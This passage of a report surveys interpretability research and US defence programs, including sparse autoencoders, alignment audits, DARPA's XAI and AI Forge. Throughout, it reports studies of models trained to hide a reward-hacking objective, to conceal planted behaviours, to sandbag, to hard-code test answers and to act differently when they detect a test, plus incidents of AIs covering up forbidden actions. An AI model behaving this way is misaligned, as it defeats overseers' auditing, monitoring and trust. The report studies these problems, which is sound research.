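The first term of the objective rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the balance between them. Researchers also limit the size of the weights in W₂ so that training can't reduce the penalty just by shrinking z and enlarging W₂.

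Suppose a layer has two units but represents three concepts: wheels as the direction (1, 0), roads as (0, 1) and snow as (0.6, 0.8). On one photograph it returns (3, 4). A sparse autoencoder can rebuild this perfectly as 3 of wheels plus 4 of roads, or as 5 of snow. The sparsity penalty, λ times the sum of these amounts, is 7λ for the first answer and 5λ for the second, so it favours snow even if the photograph shows a truck on a road with no snow. The preference for few features comes from the researchers' objective, which does not measure whether the rest of the network uses those features.

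The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features. If the true strength of a single feature is 5, the objective becomes (5 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 5 − λ/2. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues changed the design to reduce such side effects. A common alternative drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies that version to a network trained on brain recordings.

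### Searching for a planted objective

Nobody has a list of a language model's real aims to check an audit against, so researchers train a model to have an aim they already know. According to *Spilling the Beans* (2025), which describes a related auditing method, Marks and colleagues trained a language model for their 2025 audit with a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, that had exploitable flaws. The language model learned to aim for high scores by exploiting the flaws, and further training taught it to conceal this objective. Four teams looked for the objective without knowing what it was, and three found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

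The XAI program's closest equivalent was Charles River's study of StarCraft II agents with planted faults.

| | StarCraft II agents | The 2025 audit |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers planted | A rule that made the agent stop shooting in certain situations | An objective of exploiting flaws in the scoring |
| Concealment | None | Training to hide the objective |
| Who investigated | Experienced players, whom CAMEL gave explanations | Teams with auditing tools |
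| Measure of success | The players' mental models and game scores | Whether the team identified the objective |

The StarCraft players received explanations that referred to enemies and marines they could see, while the auditors had to work out what kind of thing to look for. Carnegie Mellon's study of tampered classifiers was closer to an audit in this respect, although its participants knew they were looking for a trigger.

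An auditor also has to trace scattered symptoms to a common cause. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) studied people who used a structured review to look for bugs in an agent. They suggest that labelling observations may have helped knowledgeable users think beyond individual instances.

Three successes out of four is encouraging, but the test involved only one model and four teams. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cautions that in the company's earlier experiments with this kind of audit, the interpretability tools that worked did so by helping the auditor trace odd behaviour to the training data that caused it. Outside inspectors may not have that data, and real misalignment may not come from any identifiable part of it.

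Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing tools on a larger scale, with an AI agent as the investigator. They planted 14 behaviours in a Meta language model by two methods, training it either on example conversations or on documents that described the behaviour. They then trained the models in two ways not to reveal the behaviour when asked, producing 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, had 16 attempts at each model with each tool and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

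| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Helper model writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Helper model prompts the target to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Helper model supplies varied openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

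The three most successful tools don't look inside the model. On models trained on documents with the milder concealment training, tools that read or change the activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by three or four points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall for any type of model, though they helped in one case, where the investigator identified a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts with them and 1 of 16 without. With two of the tools that don't look inside the model, the investigator identified it in 15 of 16.

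Some of these failures resemble those in the program's user studies. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The autoencoder highlighted features for the format of competitive programming problems, a strong clue, but the AI investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Investigators that read summaries of test conversations questioned the target only about a third as often as those without them. The program's psychologists had worried that explanations would make people less curious, and something similar evidently happens with AI agents.

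Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and better investigators may learn more from the same clues. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another 2025 exercise in which teams that could only talk to the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests. They also note that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge during ordinary training, because the narrow retraining used to plant them changes a small, readable part of the network.

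### Features in networks that have learned nothing

The 2018 randomisation test checked whether saliency maps change when a network loses what it has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran an equivalent test for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers. They then trained autoencoders on the original and random versions, sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and had a language model describe each feature.

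To score a description, the researchers marked words in example sentences and asked the language model which sentences had the right words marked. The score is the chance that it rates a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the larger models, features from trained and random networks got similar scores. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, and the scores were close to chance.

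So a high score doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model has learned. A feature that responds only to the word "the" is easy to describe, and even a network with random weights responds differently to "the" than to other words.

Heap and colleagues offer a partial defence. Language itself has a sparse structure, since most concepts are absent from most sentences, and a random network may preserve that structure. An autoencoder might therefore be describing a random network quite accurately. The features also differ in a way that the usual scores miss. If pₜ is the share of a feature's activation that falls on word t, its spread over different words is

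H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A feature that responds to one word has a spread of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has a spread of 3. The spread rose in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, but stayed low in random models. Earlier work on chess-playing networks also found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

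The defence rebuts the claim that sparse autoencoders find only describable noise, but it doesn't justify using the scores as evidence that autoencoders work, as many researchers had done. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known, and they recovered only 9% of those features.

### A simpler method that worked better

Google DeepMind's interpretability team asked whether sparse autoencoders could do anything useful that simpler tools couldn't. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a test comparing them with a linear probe at recognising harmful requests. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a layer's activations, much like the logistic regression that Mueller and colleagues gave as an example of a readable model. The team trained the probe on about 4,000 prompts labelled as harmful or harmless.

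The team expected the autoencoder to do better on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, because a probe using only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental cues. They tested this with new datasets and new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

| Input to the probe | Result |
|---|---|
| All the layer's activations | Nearly perfect, including on new kinds of prompt |
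| One autoencoder feature | Could not fit even the training examples |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Good on familiar prompts, clearly worse on new ones |

Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the reconstructed activations, x̂, also did worse on new prompts than one trained on the originals, so the reconstruction had probably lost important information.

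The autoencoder did reveal accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as whether they ended in brackets. These differences are the same kind of flaw as the roads in the truck photographs, and the team removed them before making the comparison. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simpler methods could detect such flaws about as well, and that adding autoencoders to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results.

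Smith and colleagues stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders but still recommended using them to explore mysterious failures. They also pointed out that it is hard to tell a fundamental flaw from one that researchers could fix. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* similarly argues for continuing with more ambitious versions even if current ones are disappointing.

The best reply to the negative results is that developers need labelled examples, such as harmful requests, to build a probe, so they can't use one to find a behaviour nobody has thought of. Auditors often have to do exactly that. Sparse autoencoders need no labels and might point auditors to such a behaviour, as they did for the model with the hidden bias against AI regulation. But other tools did so more often, and auditors still have to recognise the important feature among thousands.

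### What written reasoning leaves out

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers and automated monitors check it for problems. This reasoning is better evidence of how a model reached its answer than the justifications written by Berkeley's second network, because the same model produces both the reasoning and the answer, and the answer can depend on what the model has written. But a model can leave out something important, and a reader may not notice the omission if every sentence seems reasonable.

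To measure such omissions, researchers need another way to see what the model represents internally. Anthropic built one by training two copies of a model. The first copy describes an activation from the original model in text, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Both are rewarded when the reconstruction closely matches the original activation, so a description scores well only if it carries information about that activation. Berkeley's network was instead rewarded for writing what a person would have written.

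This is an improvement, but the training still does not explicitly encourage faithful explanations, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). The descriptions became more informative during training, but some describe things that aren't there. For example, one quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not contain it. Readers can check that kind of error against the text, but a false description of the model's internal reasoning is much harder to catch.

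Anthropic used the tool to look for signs that Claude had identified a situation as a test without writing so.

| Setting | Transcripts or problems with such signs |
|---|---|
| Safety test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test | 26% |
| Real conversations with users | Under 1% |

In the safety test, Claude never wrote that it might be in a test. The low figure for real conversations suggests that the tool doesn't report suspicion everywhere. The percentages count cases in which the activations seemed to represent something that the written reasoning left out, but they don't show that it affected what Claude did. The omission still matters when judging a safety test. If a model behaves well because the situation looks like a test, a developer who reads only the written reasoning couldn't tell.

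Anthropic also tried the tool in another audit of a deliberately misaligned model, whose hidden motivation led it to add chocolate to every recipe and ask for tips. AI agents acting as auditors had to find this motivation without seeing the training data that caused it. They succeeded less than 3% of the time without the tool, even when they had other interpretability tools, and 12% to 15% of the time with it, so they still usually failed.

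Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. On 2 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a guide to monitorability, which is how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring methods could degrade.

### From full explanation to monitoring

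A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team had announced its move from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI, with experiments to measure progress. The team judged that a partial understanding could be enough for useful tasks, such as detecting whether a model is only pretending to be aligned.

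Others think that researchers gave up on full explanation too soon. Nick Cammarata, one of Olah's co-authors on *Zoom In*, argues that they misread the evidence for superposition. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports that almost none of the units in the last layer of an early image network were easy to interpret, but that 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. If this holds generally, researchers could study a network's own units, as Bau's group did in 2017, without first training an autoencoder to untangle them. Cammarata calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. A unit that is easy to interpret may also contribute little to a given answer, so researchers would still have to switch it off to see its effect.

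Meanwhile, companies are using simpler tools. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating on the task. Goodfire built probes that detect this signal while the model is running. The probes can alert a developer to cheating, but they don't explain how the network came to cheat.

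Anthropic's interpretability team had tried for longer than most to explain networks fully, by breaking them into understandable components and describing how those components produce behaviour. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted much of its effort to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misalignment that a model does not verbalise and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research. It also wants to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. In May 2026, Anthropic considered its tool for turning activations into text too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training, though it had already used the tool to audit models before release.

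Lindsey gives two practical reasons for the change. First, newer models can do more without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Second, AI systems have misbehaved in real incidents, including cyberattacks on people and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to them.

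The team also explains the causes of misalignment in these incidents to the public. Most of those readers, like DARPA's analyst, cannot look inside the network to check the explanations.

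## Defence work after the program, from toolkit to AI Forge, 2021–2026

DARPA designed the XAI program for analysts and operators, but after 2021 the Pentagon paid to develop the program's software as a tool for testing AI systems. Meanwhile, DARPA tried other ways of deciding when to trust a machine, and in 2026 it again made interpretability the stated goal of a research program.

### The Explainable AI Toolkit

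In 2016 DARPA promised that the program would leave behind a library of software toolkits. It kept that promise through a one-year follow-on project in which Kitware, a software company that had taken part in the original program, built the first version of the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK). The free, open-source toolkit combines a searchable repository of separate contributions with a common software framework. Its material falls into two categories, analytics and autonomy, much like the program's two test areas.

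The framework probably matters more than the repository. Each team wrote the code in the repository for its own problem, so a newcomer may need weeks to make it work on anything else. The framework's package for saliency maps, xaitk-saliency, gives different methods a common interface and includes RISE, which hides random parts of a picture. According to XAITK, the package covers image classification, image comparison, object detection and reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward.

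In *Xaitk-Saliency*, Hu, Tunison and colleagues describe saliency maps as showing which input features an algorithm "paid attention to". That overstates what some methods show, given the 2018 randomisation tests. But a tester, unlike a busy analyst, has time to check a suspicious map by altering the image and rerunning the model.

Early on, Kitware sought a customer in the Joint AI Center, then the Pentagon's main AI office. The saliency package was "a centerpiece" of their talks about adding explanations to the center's testing. The center's successor, the Chief Digital and AI Office, later hired Kitware to work on a shared set of testing tools. Kitware (2024) announced a second contract that November, worth $2.2 million, covering XAITK and a companion toolkit that measures how well image models perform in unfamiliar conditions.

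XAITK found an institution willing to pay for it, which many DARPA projects never do. But the contracts don't show that testers have used it to decide whether a system should enter service. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes broad availability across the Pentagon as a goal. This report has no documented case of fielded use, although the Pentagon might not publish one. The tools also lag behind newer models. XAITK's saliency package is for images and agents, and Kitware's *AI Test, Evaluation, and Assurance* lists a separate toolkit, still in development, for evaluating generative AI.

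### In the Moment: alignment as agreement with a person

A tester can mark a truck classifier right or wrong because the photograph either contains a truck or doesn't. But some military decisions have no definite right answer. For example, equally experienced medics may disagree about whom to help first when there are more casualties than one medic can treat.

In 2022, DARPA announced In the Moment, a program for decisions of this kind. Matt Turek had presented it the year before alongside the results of the XAI program. In the Moment's main test problem is medical triage, and its measure of success is how closely a machine's choices match those of trusted human decision-makers. DARPA calls this match "alignment".

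To build the score, researchers choose attributes on which good decision-makers differ, such as how much weight they give to whether a patient is to blame for the injuries. They present people with scenarios that force a choice and build a profile of each person from the answers. They then test the machine on scenarios too and compare its profile with that of the person it is supposed to resemble.

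A simplified version with one attribute and invented numbers shows what such a score can miss. Suppose a medic faces ten scenarios, each with one patient who caused the accident and one who didn't, and she treats the blameless patient first in five of them. If h is her share of such choices and a is the machine's, a simple score is

alignment = 1 − |h − a|

| | Share favouring the blameless patient | Alignment score | Same choice as the medic |
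|---|---|---|---|
| Medic | 0.5 | | |
| System A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 9 of 10 |
| System B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 of 10 |

System B gets a perfect score although it disagrees with the medic in every scenario, favouring the blameless patient in exactly the five where she doesn't. Counting identical choices would reveal this, and adding a second attribute, such as the severity of the injuries, might too. But researchers want profiles because they are supposed to predict what the medic and the machine will do in new scenarios, whereas a count of identical choices describes only the scenarios tested.

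This is a much narrower idea than alignment in the usual sense, which concerns what a system pursues, because In the Moment compares only the system's choices with the medic's. A machine would get the same score whether it matched the medic by weighing the same considerations, by copying a pattern in her answers, or because it had recognised a test. The score also depends on which medic the machine is compared with. Two machines that match different medics can both be highly aligned and still treat different patients first, so somebody has to decide which medic the army wants to copy.

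The approach does avoid one weakness of the XAI program, because it scores a machine only on its choices, so nobody has to believe the machine's explanation of them. People may well be more willing to delegate to a machine that decides as they would, but their willingness wouldn't show that it still decides that way outside the test.

### Planted faults and logical proofs

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, took on a problem with definite answers. In its TrojAI program, research teams receive trained models, some of which contain a planted fault like the triggers that Carnegie Mellon's volunteers hunted for, and have to detect which ones. A detector gives each model a probability p of containing a fault, and one of the scores is the average of

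−log p for a tampered model, and −log(1 − p) for a clean one

Lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, a detector that gives a tampered model a 0.9 probability of having been tampered with scores 0.11, and one that gives it 0.1 scores 2.30, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply.

A detector can score well without explaining anything. That may be enough for a buyer, who can reject a suspicious model without knowing what the trigger looks like, but a developer who wants to repair the model needs to know more. As with the planted behaviours in alignment audits, a good score on planted triggers may not carry over to faults that arise by accident.

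DARPA's CLARA program (2026), short for Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering, takes nearly the opposite approach and requires explanations in logical form. Its teams are to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software derives conclusions from explicit rules. Such a system might explain that it labeled an object "truck" because the object has a cab and a flatbed, and any object with both is a truck. A computer can check that the label follows from those features and the rule.

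The proof is only as reliable as its premises, though. If a neural network supplied the premise that the object has a cab, the proof doesn't show what the network responded to. UCLA's and-or graphs had the same problem. With CLARA, DARPA is betting that learning can now make rule-based systems less brittle and cheaper to build.

### The AI Action Plan's request

In July 2025, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* called for DARPA to lead a technology program to advance "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". DARPA would collaborate with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The plan argued that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, so its behaviour is hard to predict, which makes it hard to use where lives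 are at stake. DARPA had made a similar argument for the XAI program in 2016.

In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies (those building the most advanced models) and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. The workshop produced the agenda for a program called AI Forge. It has 15 research challenges, five each for interpretability, AI control, and adversarial robustness (a system's ability to keep working under deliberate attack). DARPA and NSF announced AI Forge on 1 June 2026 and gave universities three weeks to describe what they could contribute. DARPA received nearly 130 responses.

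DARPA justifies AI Forge by arguing that companies neglect some national security problems because they offer no immediate commercial payoff. Matthew Marge, AI Forge's program manager, says more bluntly in his slides for a talk, *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), that "the market will not solve this organically".

This argument is hard to support for interpretability in general, because companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire have funded some of the field's best-known work. It is stronger for particular problems, such as finding out why an agent failed during an operation when the investigators have no access to the model's internals. Companies can study the internals of their own models, so they have less reason to develop methods for people who can't. DARPA says it wants to complement commercial work, and hopes to make work on these problems less risky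 so that companies will invest in it.

### How the forum works

AI Forge funds university-led research projects, which it calls Project Ventures. The nonprofit Riverside Research administers the forum that selects and manages them, and the company GovSignals runs its online platform. DARPA leads the governing council, and NSF co-leads it.

GovSignals' *About AI Forge* describes how projects are selected and run. A university submits one abstract of up to five pages on one challenge. The council invites some applicants to a Pitch Day and chooses the winners, and Riverside Research then negotiates the contracts. Each project runs for 12 months and ends with a demonstration to the council.

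The arrangement differs from the XAI program in almost every respect.

| | XAI program | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads the projects | Companies, universities and research institutes | US universities and military academies |
| Length | About four years | Up to one year |
| Expected cost of a team or project | $800,000 to $2 million a year | $750,000 to $3 million or more |
| Researchers from abroad | Could take part | Need approval, and can't lead without permanent residence |
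| Research agenda | Set in the 2016 call | Revised every six months |

*AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA's request for information to universities, gives the cost range for AI Forge. DARPA expected to make "several" awards a year. In the first cycle, each project had a lower ceiling of $1.5 million, including labour and overheads but not computing. Six awards at that ceiling would cost $9 million, about half the XAI program's budget for fiscal 2018.

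A year is short for an AI Forge project, given that the XAI teams had 18 months just to prepare for their first common tests. The researchers can save time by studying existing models, but they will have less time to follow up a surprise like Charles River's memorising agent. A demonstration to the people who chose the project is also a weaker test than the experiments the Naval Research Laboratory was supposed to oversee, though Marge's plan for the forum includes shared infrastructure for testing and evaluation.

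The companies are central to the plan and sit on a scientific advisory board. A separate board represents the national security agencies and supplies problems and possible uses. In Marge's diagram of the forum, companies provide computing power and credits for using frontier models. In return, they get intellectual property, early releases of software, access to new talent, and security clearances for their facilities through DARPA. Outsiders can also benefit, because GovSignals tells applicants to use permissive open-source licences for their work.

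It is less clear how much access the researchers will have to the frontier models. The first cycle provides cloud access and doesn't support models that universities host themselves. Credits for a commercial model usually let a customer send prompts and receive answers. Researchers can study the model's behaviour that way, but they need its weights and activations to trace which internal components cause that behaviour. They could rent computers and study models whose weights anyone can download, but they would then have to show that their findings also hold for the closed models the agencies want to use.

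### What DARPA wants explained

DARPA calls its goal "operational interpretability". Methods have to scale to large models, fit the user's role, and produce explanations that someone can verify. Researchers also have to measure how well the methods work on benchmarks that resemble real missions. The verification requirement is the main change from the XAI program's list of measures.

#### Causes inside the model

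Many methods show only that a feature was associated with a decision. DARPA wants to know which internal mechanisms caused the decision, how those mechanisms will behave under stress, and how the model's logic shifts while it is operating. On a small scale, Bau's group had identified causal mechanisms by switching off units in an image network, and Meng and colleagues had done so by restoring internal states in a language model.

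DARPA wants to turn such demonstrations into diagnostics that predict failures. For example, a developer who finds that units responding to roads contribute to the label "truck" can predict that the model will miss trucks in meadows, then test that prediction. This is a demanding test because an explanation that only sounds right will eventually lead to a wrong prediction. Predicting failures is much harder for a large language model doing a long task, where thousands of features may contribute and other parts of the network may take over when a researcher switches one off.

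DARPA also says researchers could apply the same tools to models trained on scientific data, and perhaps extract concepts that people haven't thought of.

#### Failures with a long history

An agent may fail because of something that happened many steps earlier, and investigators may have no access to its internals. DARPA wants methods that find the root cause from behaviour alone, along with monitoring and records that would support an investigation.

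Suppose an agent takes 50 steps to order spare parts and sends them to the wrong base. The investigators have saved the state after every step, and they restart the agent 20 times from each saved point.

| Restarted | Runs that fail |
|---|---|
| From the beginning | 1 of 20 |
| After step 11 | 1 of 20 |
| After step 12 | 15 of 20 |
| After step 40 | 15 of 20 |
| After step 41 | 20 of 20 |

At step 12 the agent copied an old address into its notes, and at step 41 it skipped a check that would sometimes have caught the error. Repeating the exercise for all 50 steps takes 1,000 runs, which is feasible in a simulator. But operators can't rewind a real mission, and they will often have an incomplete record of what the agent saw.

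Even with perfect records, the table doesn't show who is responsible, because the person who left the old address in the system, the developer who made the check optional and the operator who didn't look at the order all contributed. CAMEL's developers had similar trouble choosing among counterfactuals. DARPA wants the results to help assign accountability, so investigators will need a rule for choosing among causes as well as a method for finding them.

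#### Explanations without an expert

Experts currently do much of this work by hand, and there are too few of them to cover every model and mission. DARPA therefore wants systems that write explanations automatically, for different users and for text, images, sound and other sensor data. A developer might receive a list of internal features, while an operator might receive a short warning about the conditions in which the model fails.

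Tailoring an explanation to a particular reader makes it more useful, but also makes it easier to produce one that the reader will accept even if it is wrong. DARPA asks for continuous verification so that helpful explanations don't become "a vector for deception" or a new source of error.

Verifying the explanations is the hard part. Heap and colleagues tested an automatic score for explanations and found that it hardly distinguished trained networks from random ones. A system that checked its explanations with this score could approve many that reveal nothing about what the model has learned. It would be safer to use each explanation to predict what the model will do after a specific change, and to count how often the prediction is wrong.

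#### Agents that plan and remember

For systems that act, DARPA wants to ask why a model took a certain sequence of actions instead of why it produced a certain word. An agent sets goals, makes plans, uses tools and updates its memory, and a fault in any of these can affect the rest. The XAI program's autonomy teams faced the same problem with simulated drones, but their agents didn't write code or send messages.

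DARPA suggests looking for behavioural "fingerprints" of common failures, which might also link odd behaviour to a particular part of the agent or its training. When a monitor detects that an agent has departed from its operator's intent, the tools should produce testable hypotheses about the cause. DARPA also hopes to reconstruct the agent's internal state and show how far ahead it is planning. That could tell an operator whether a drone turned left to avoid a hill or to save its battery.

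A log of the agent's written plans and tool calls is an obvious place to start and much easier to obtain than its internal state, but it omits whatever the model doesn't write down.

#### Science beyond the experts

The last interpretability challenge concerns AI systems that do scientific research and know more than the people judging them. DARPA wants ways to evaluate both results that a computer or laboratory can check, such as code, proofs and experiments, and results that depend on judgement, such as causal accounts and decisions about what to study. It also wants the evidence packaged so that other scientists can trace and reproduce it.

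AI systems would do some of the judging, so researchers also have to test those systems, for example by giving them work with known errors and counting how many they find.

This is an odd fit for interpretability, because a mathematician can verify a proof without knowing how the system found it, and a system that explains its method accurately can still be wrong about chemistry.

### A second agenda and no announced winners

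The organisers evidently came to a similar view. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges for the second cycle, down from 15, and places the evaluation of scientific results under a new heading, AI assurance. By then the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The only two remaining interpretability challenges are predicting emerging failures and establishing what caused a failure and how to correct it. Automated explanations and agents are no longer separate challenges, though both could fit under the new headings. The revised agenda is easier to test because researchers can check whether a warning came before the failure. It also puts less emphasis on end users, the XAI program's original concern.

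By late August 2026, applications for the first cycle had closed, and the forum's website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. No award announcement had been found by early December, although notices of such contracts can take months to appear.

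## Does security funding of interpretability serve alignment?

Armed forces pay for interpretability because they want to use AI systems. Alignment researchers want it because those systems may have aims that nobody intended. One research budget could serve both groups if the following argument holds:

1. Armed forces need systems whose behaviour they can predict.
2. Predicting a system's behaviour requires knowing what drives it.
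3. Knowing what drives a system also reveals misaligned aims.
4. Military money for interpretability therefore also pays for alignment research.

### How much predictability armed forces need

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) requested DARPA's new program because of AI's unpredictability. *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, went further and called unpredictability unacceptable in defence and intelligence work. The Marine Corps has warned about trusting generative AI even when less is at stake, according to the trade publication Breaking Defense.

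In 2021, the National Security Commission on AI predicted that if AI systems were unpredictable in harmful ways, leaders would not adopt them, operators would not use them, and Congress would not fund them.

The Pentagon has not waited for predictable systems, though. The White House wants it to "aggressively adopt AI" and asks for regular comparisons of AI adoption by American and rival security agencies. The pressure to keep up with rivals gives officials a reason to field systems they don't fully understand.

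DARPA also accepts some unpredictability in return for other benefits. One AI Forge challenge concerns systems that continue to learn during a mission. Such a system may later behave differently than it did in testing, and an enemy can try to corrupt the data it learns from. DARPA holds that the benefits outweigh these risks, which it asks researchers to reduce. Armed forces need predictable systems, but they will sometimes accept less predictability for more speed or adaptability.

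### Whether soldiers need explanations

An army that needs predictable systems may not need to look inside them. In a 2024 article in *Ethics and Information Technology*, the philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood argued that explanations mainly help the people who design and troubleshoot military AI, and matter much less to those who use it in the field. He thought learning to work well with a machine mattered more for users, and that its explanations might make them less alert to its mistakes.

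Much of the experimental evidence supports him. Oregon State's participants learned to describe an agent's aims without getting better at predicting its moves, and in several experiments explanations made people more likely to accept bad advice. But this counts against the XAI program's choice of user more than against interpretability. If designers and troubleshooters benefit most, defence agencies should fund tools for them, which would be closer to what alignment researchers need.

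Testers can also predict a system from its record. If it fails in a share p of situations, the chance that it passes n independent tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A system that fails once in a thousand situations has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure. Testers who see no failures in 3,000 tests can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below one in a thousand, without knowing how the system works. But this assumes that missions resemble the tests, which isn't true for a system that misbehaves only when it detects that nobody is testing it. Such a system would pass all 3,000 tests and could still fail on missions.

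In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares relying on a model's outward behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists. An investigator may learn something from the answers, but deception is what he is trying to detect.

DARPA warns that capable agents can game an evaluation once they learn they are in one. It asks for tests that disrupt the agent's surroundings while it works, and for deliberate attempts to expose deception and drifting goals. Such tests examine only behaviour, but they can reveal a lot. Charles River removed enemies from the game its agent was playing and discovered that the agent had memorised moves. The most successful tools in Sheshadri and colleagues' audits did not use the model's internals. To predict how a system will behave in unfamiliar situations, armed forces need to know what drives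 it, but they can learn much of this by experimenting on it from outside.

### From failed missions to hidden aims

The XAI program provides little evidence about whether military-funded interpretability research can reveal misaligned aims in AI systems, because the image classifiers and simulated vehicles it studied had no hidden aims. Its teams did find accidental faults, such as the exaggerated penalties shown by Oregon State's reward bars.

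AI Forge addresses misalignment directly. In its challenges on AI control, DARPA distinguishes two problems that alignment researchers also study: goal misspecification, in which the training objective fails to capture what people want, and goal misgeneralization, in which something that worked in training fails catastrophically in a new situation. DARPA also tells designers of sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can do, to assume the agent may be untrustworthy.

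Suppose an army trains an agent to order spare parts and rewards it whenever someone marks a shortage as resolved. The agent may learn to get shortages marked as resolved whether or not the parts arrive. It would then behave well only when someone counts the deliveries. A commander who wants to predict deliveries and an auditor who wants to know the agent's aim both need to find out whether it is trying to get parts delivered or just to get shortages marked as resolved.

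The agent could deliver every part on time but favour one supplier because someone at that company tampered with the agent's training. The auditor would want to know, but a commander who judges the agent by its deliveries would have no complaint. DARPA does ask for tests that detect tampering, but researchers who get credit only for predicting failed missions have little reason to look for an aim that doesn't cause failures.

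Even a good tool for detecting hidden aims can lose its value if developers use it carelessly. Amodei wants interpretability to check training independently, as an unseen exam checks what students have learned. He advises developers to be very hesitant to train a model directly on the tool's results, and not to consult the tool too often while adjusting the training.

For example, suppose a tool misses a hidden aim 20% of the time, and developers retrain the model each time it fails the check, without removing the aim. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is

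1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

DARPA wants ways to correct agents while they run, including by changing their activations, and it also wants evidence that officials can use to certify a system. If developers use one tool for both jobs, a passed check may show only that they adjusted the model until the tool stopped detecting a problem.

### Proposals for public funding

Several groups asked for public money for interpretability in the months before the White House published its plan. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) called for sustained research funding and a federal working group on standards. They also asked the National Science Foundation and the energy and defence departments to set aside computing power for this research.

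Bau and his colleagues complained that American companies were holding back the science by keeping their models closed. Researchers who wanted to understand how models reason were concentrating on DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, because OpenAI gave them no access to the internals of its reasoning models. They recommended the National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets researchers send code to a secure computer that holds the model. The code examines or changes the model's calculations while the model runs, and the researchers get their results but can't copy the weights. Bau directs the project, so he has an interest in its funding, but a similar arrangement would help AI Forge's researchers if companies offer them only ordinary credits.

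The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo by a policy fellow, proposed funding interpretability research through agencies including DARPA, with prizes, tax credits and advance promises to buy successful products. Agencies would also work with AI companies to find and repair weaknesses in high-stakes systems, and would favour interpretable systems when buying AI. The fellow wanted interpretability to help with both military problems, such as leaked secrets, and models that scheme. The fellow acknowledged that some researchers are sceptical of interpretability, and that a safety strategy also needs evaluations and control measures.

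Other proposals were broader. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) and two other Stanford groups jointly asked for sustained federal funding of basic research, including interpretability. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, summarised another memo, which called for a research consortium with flexible funding.

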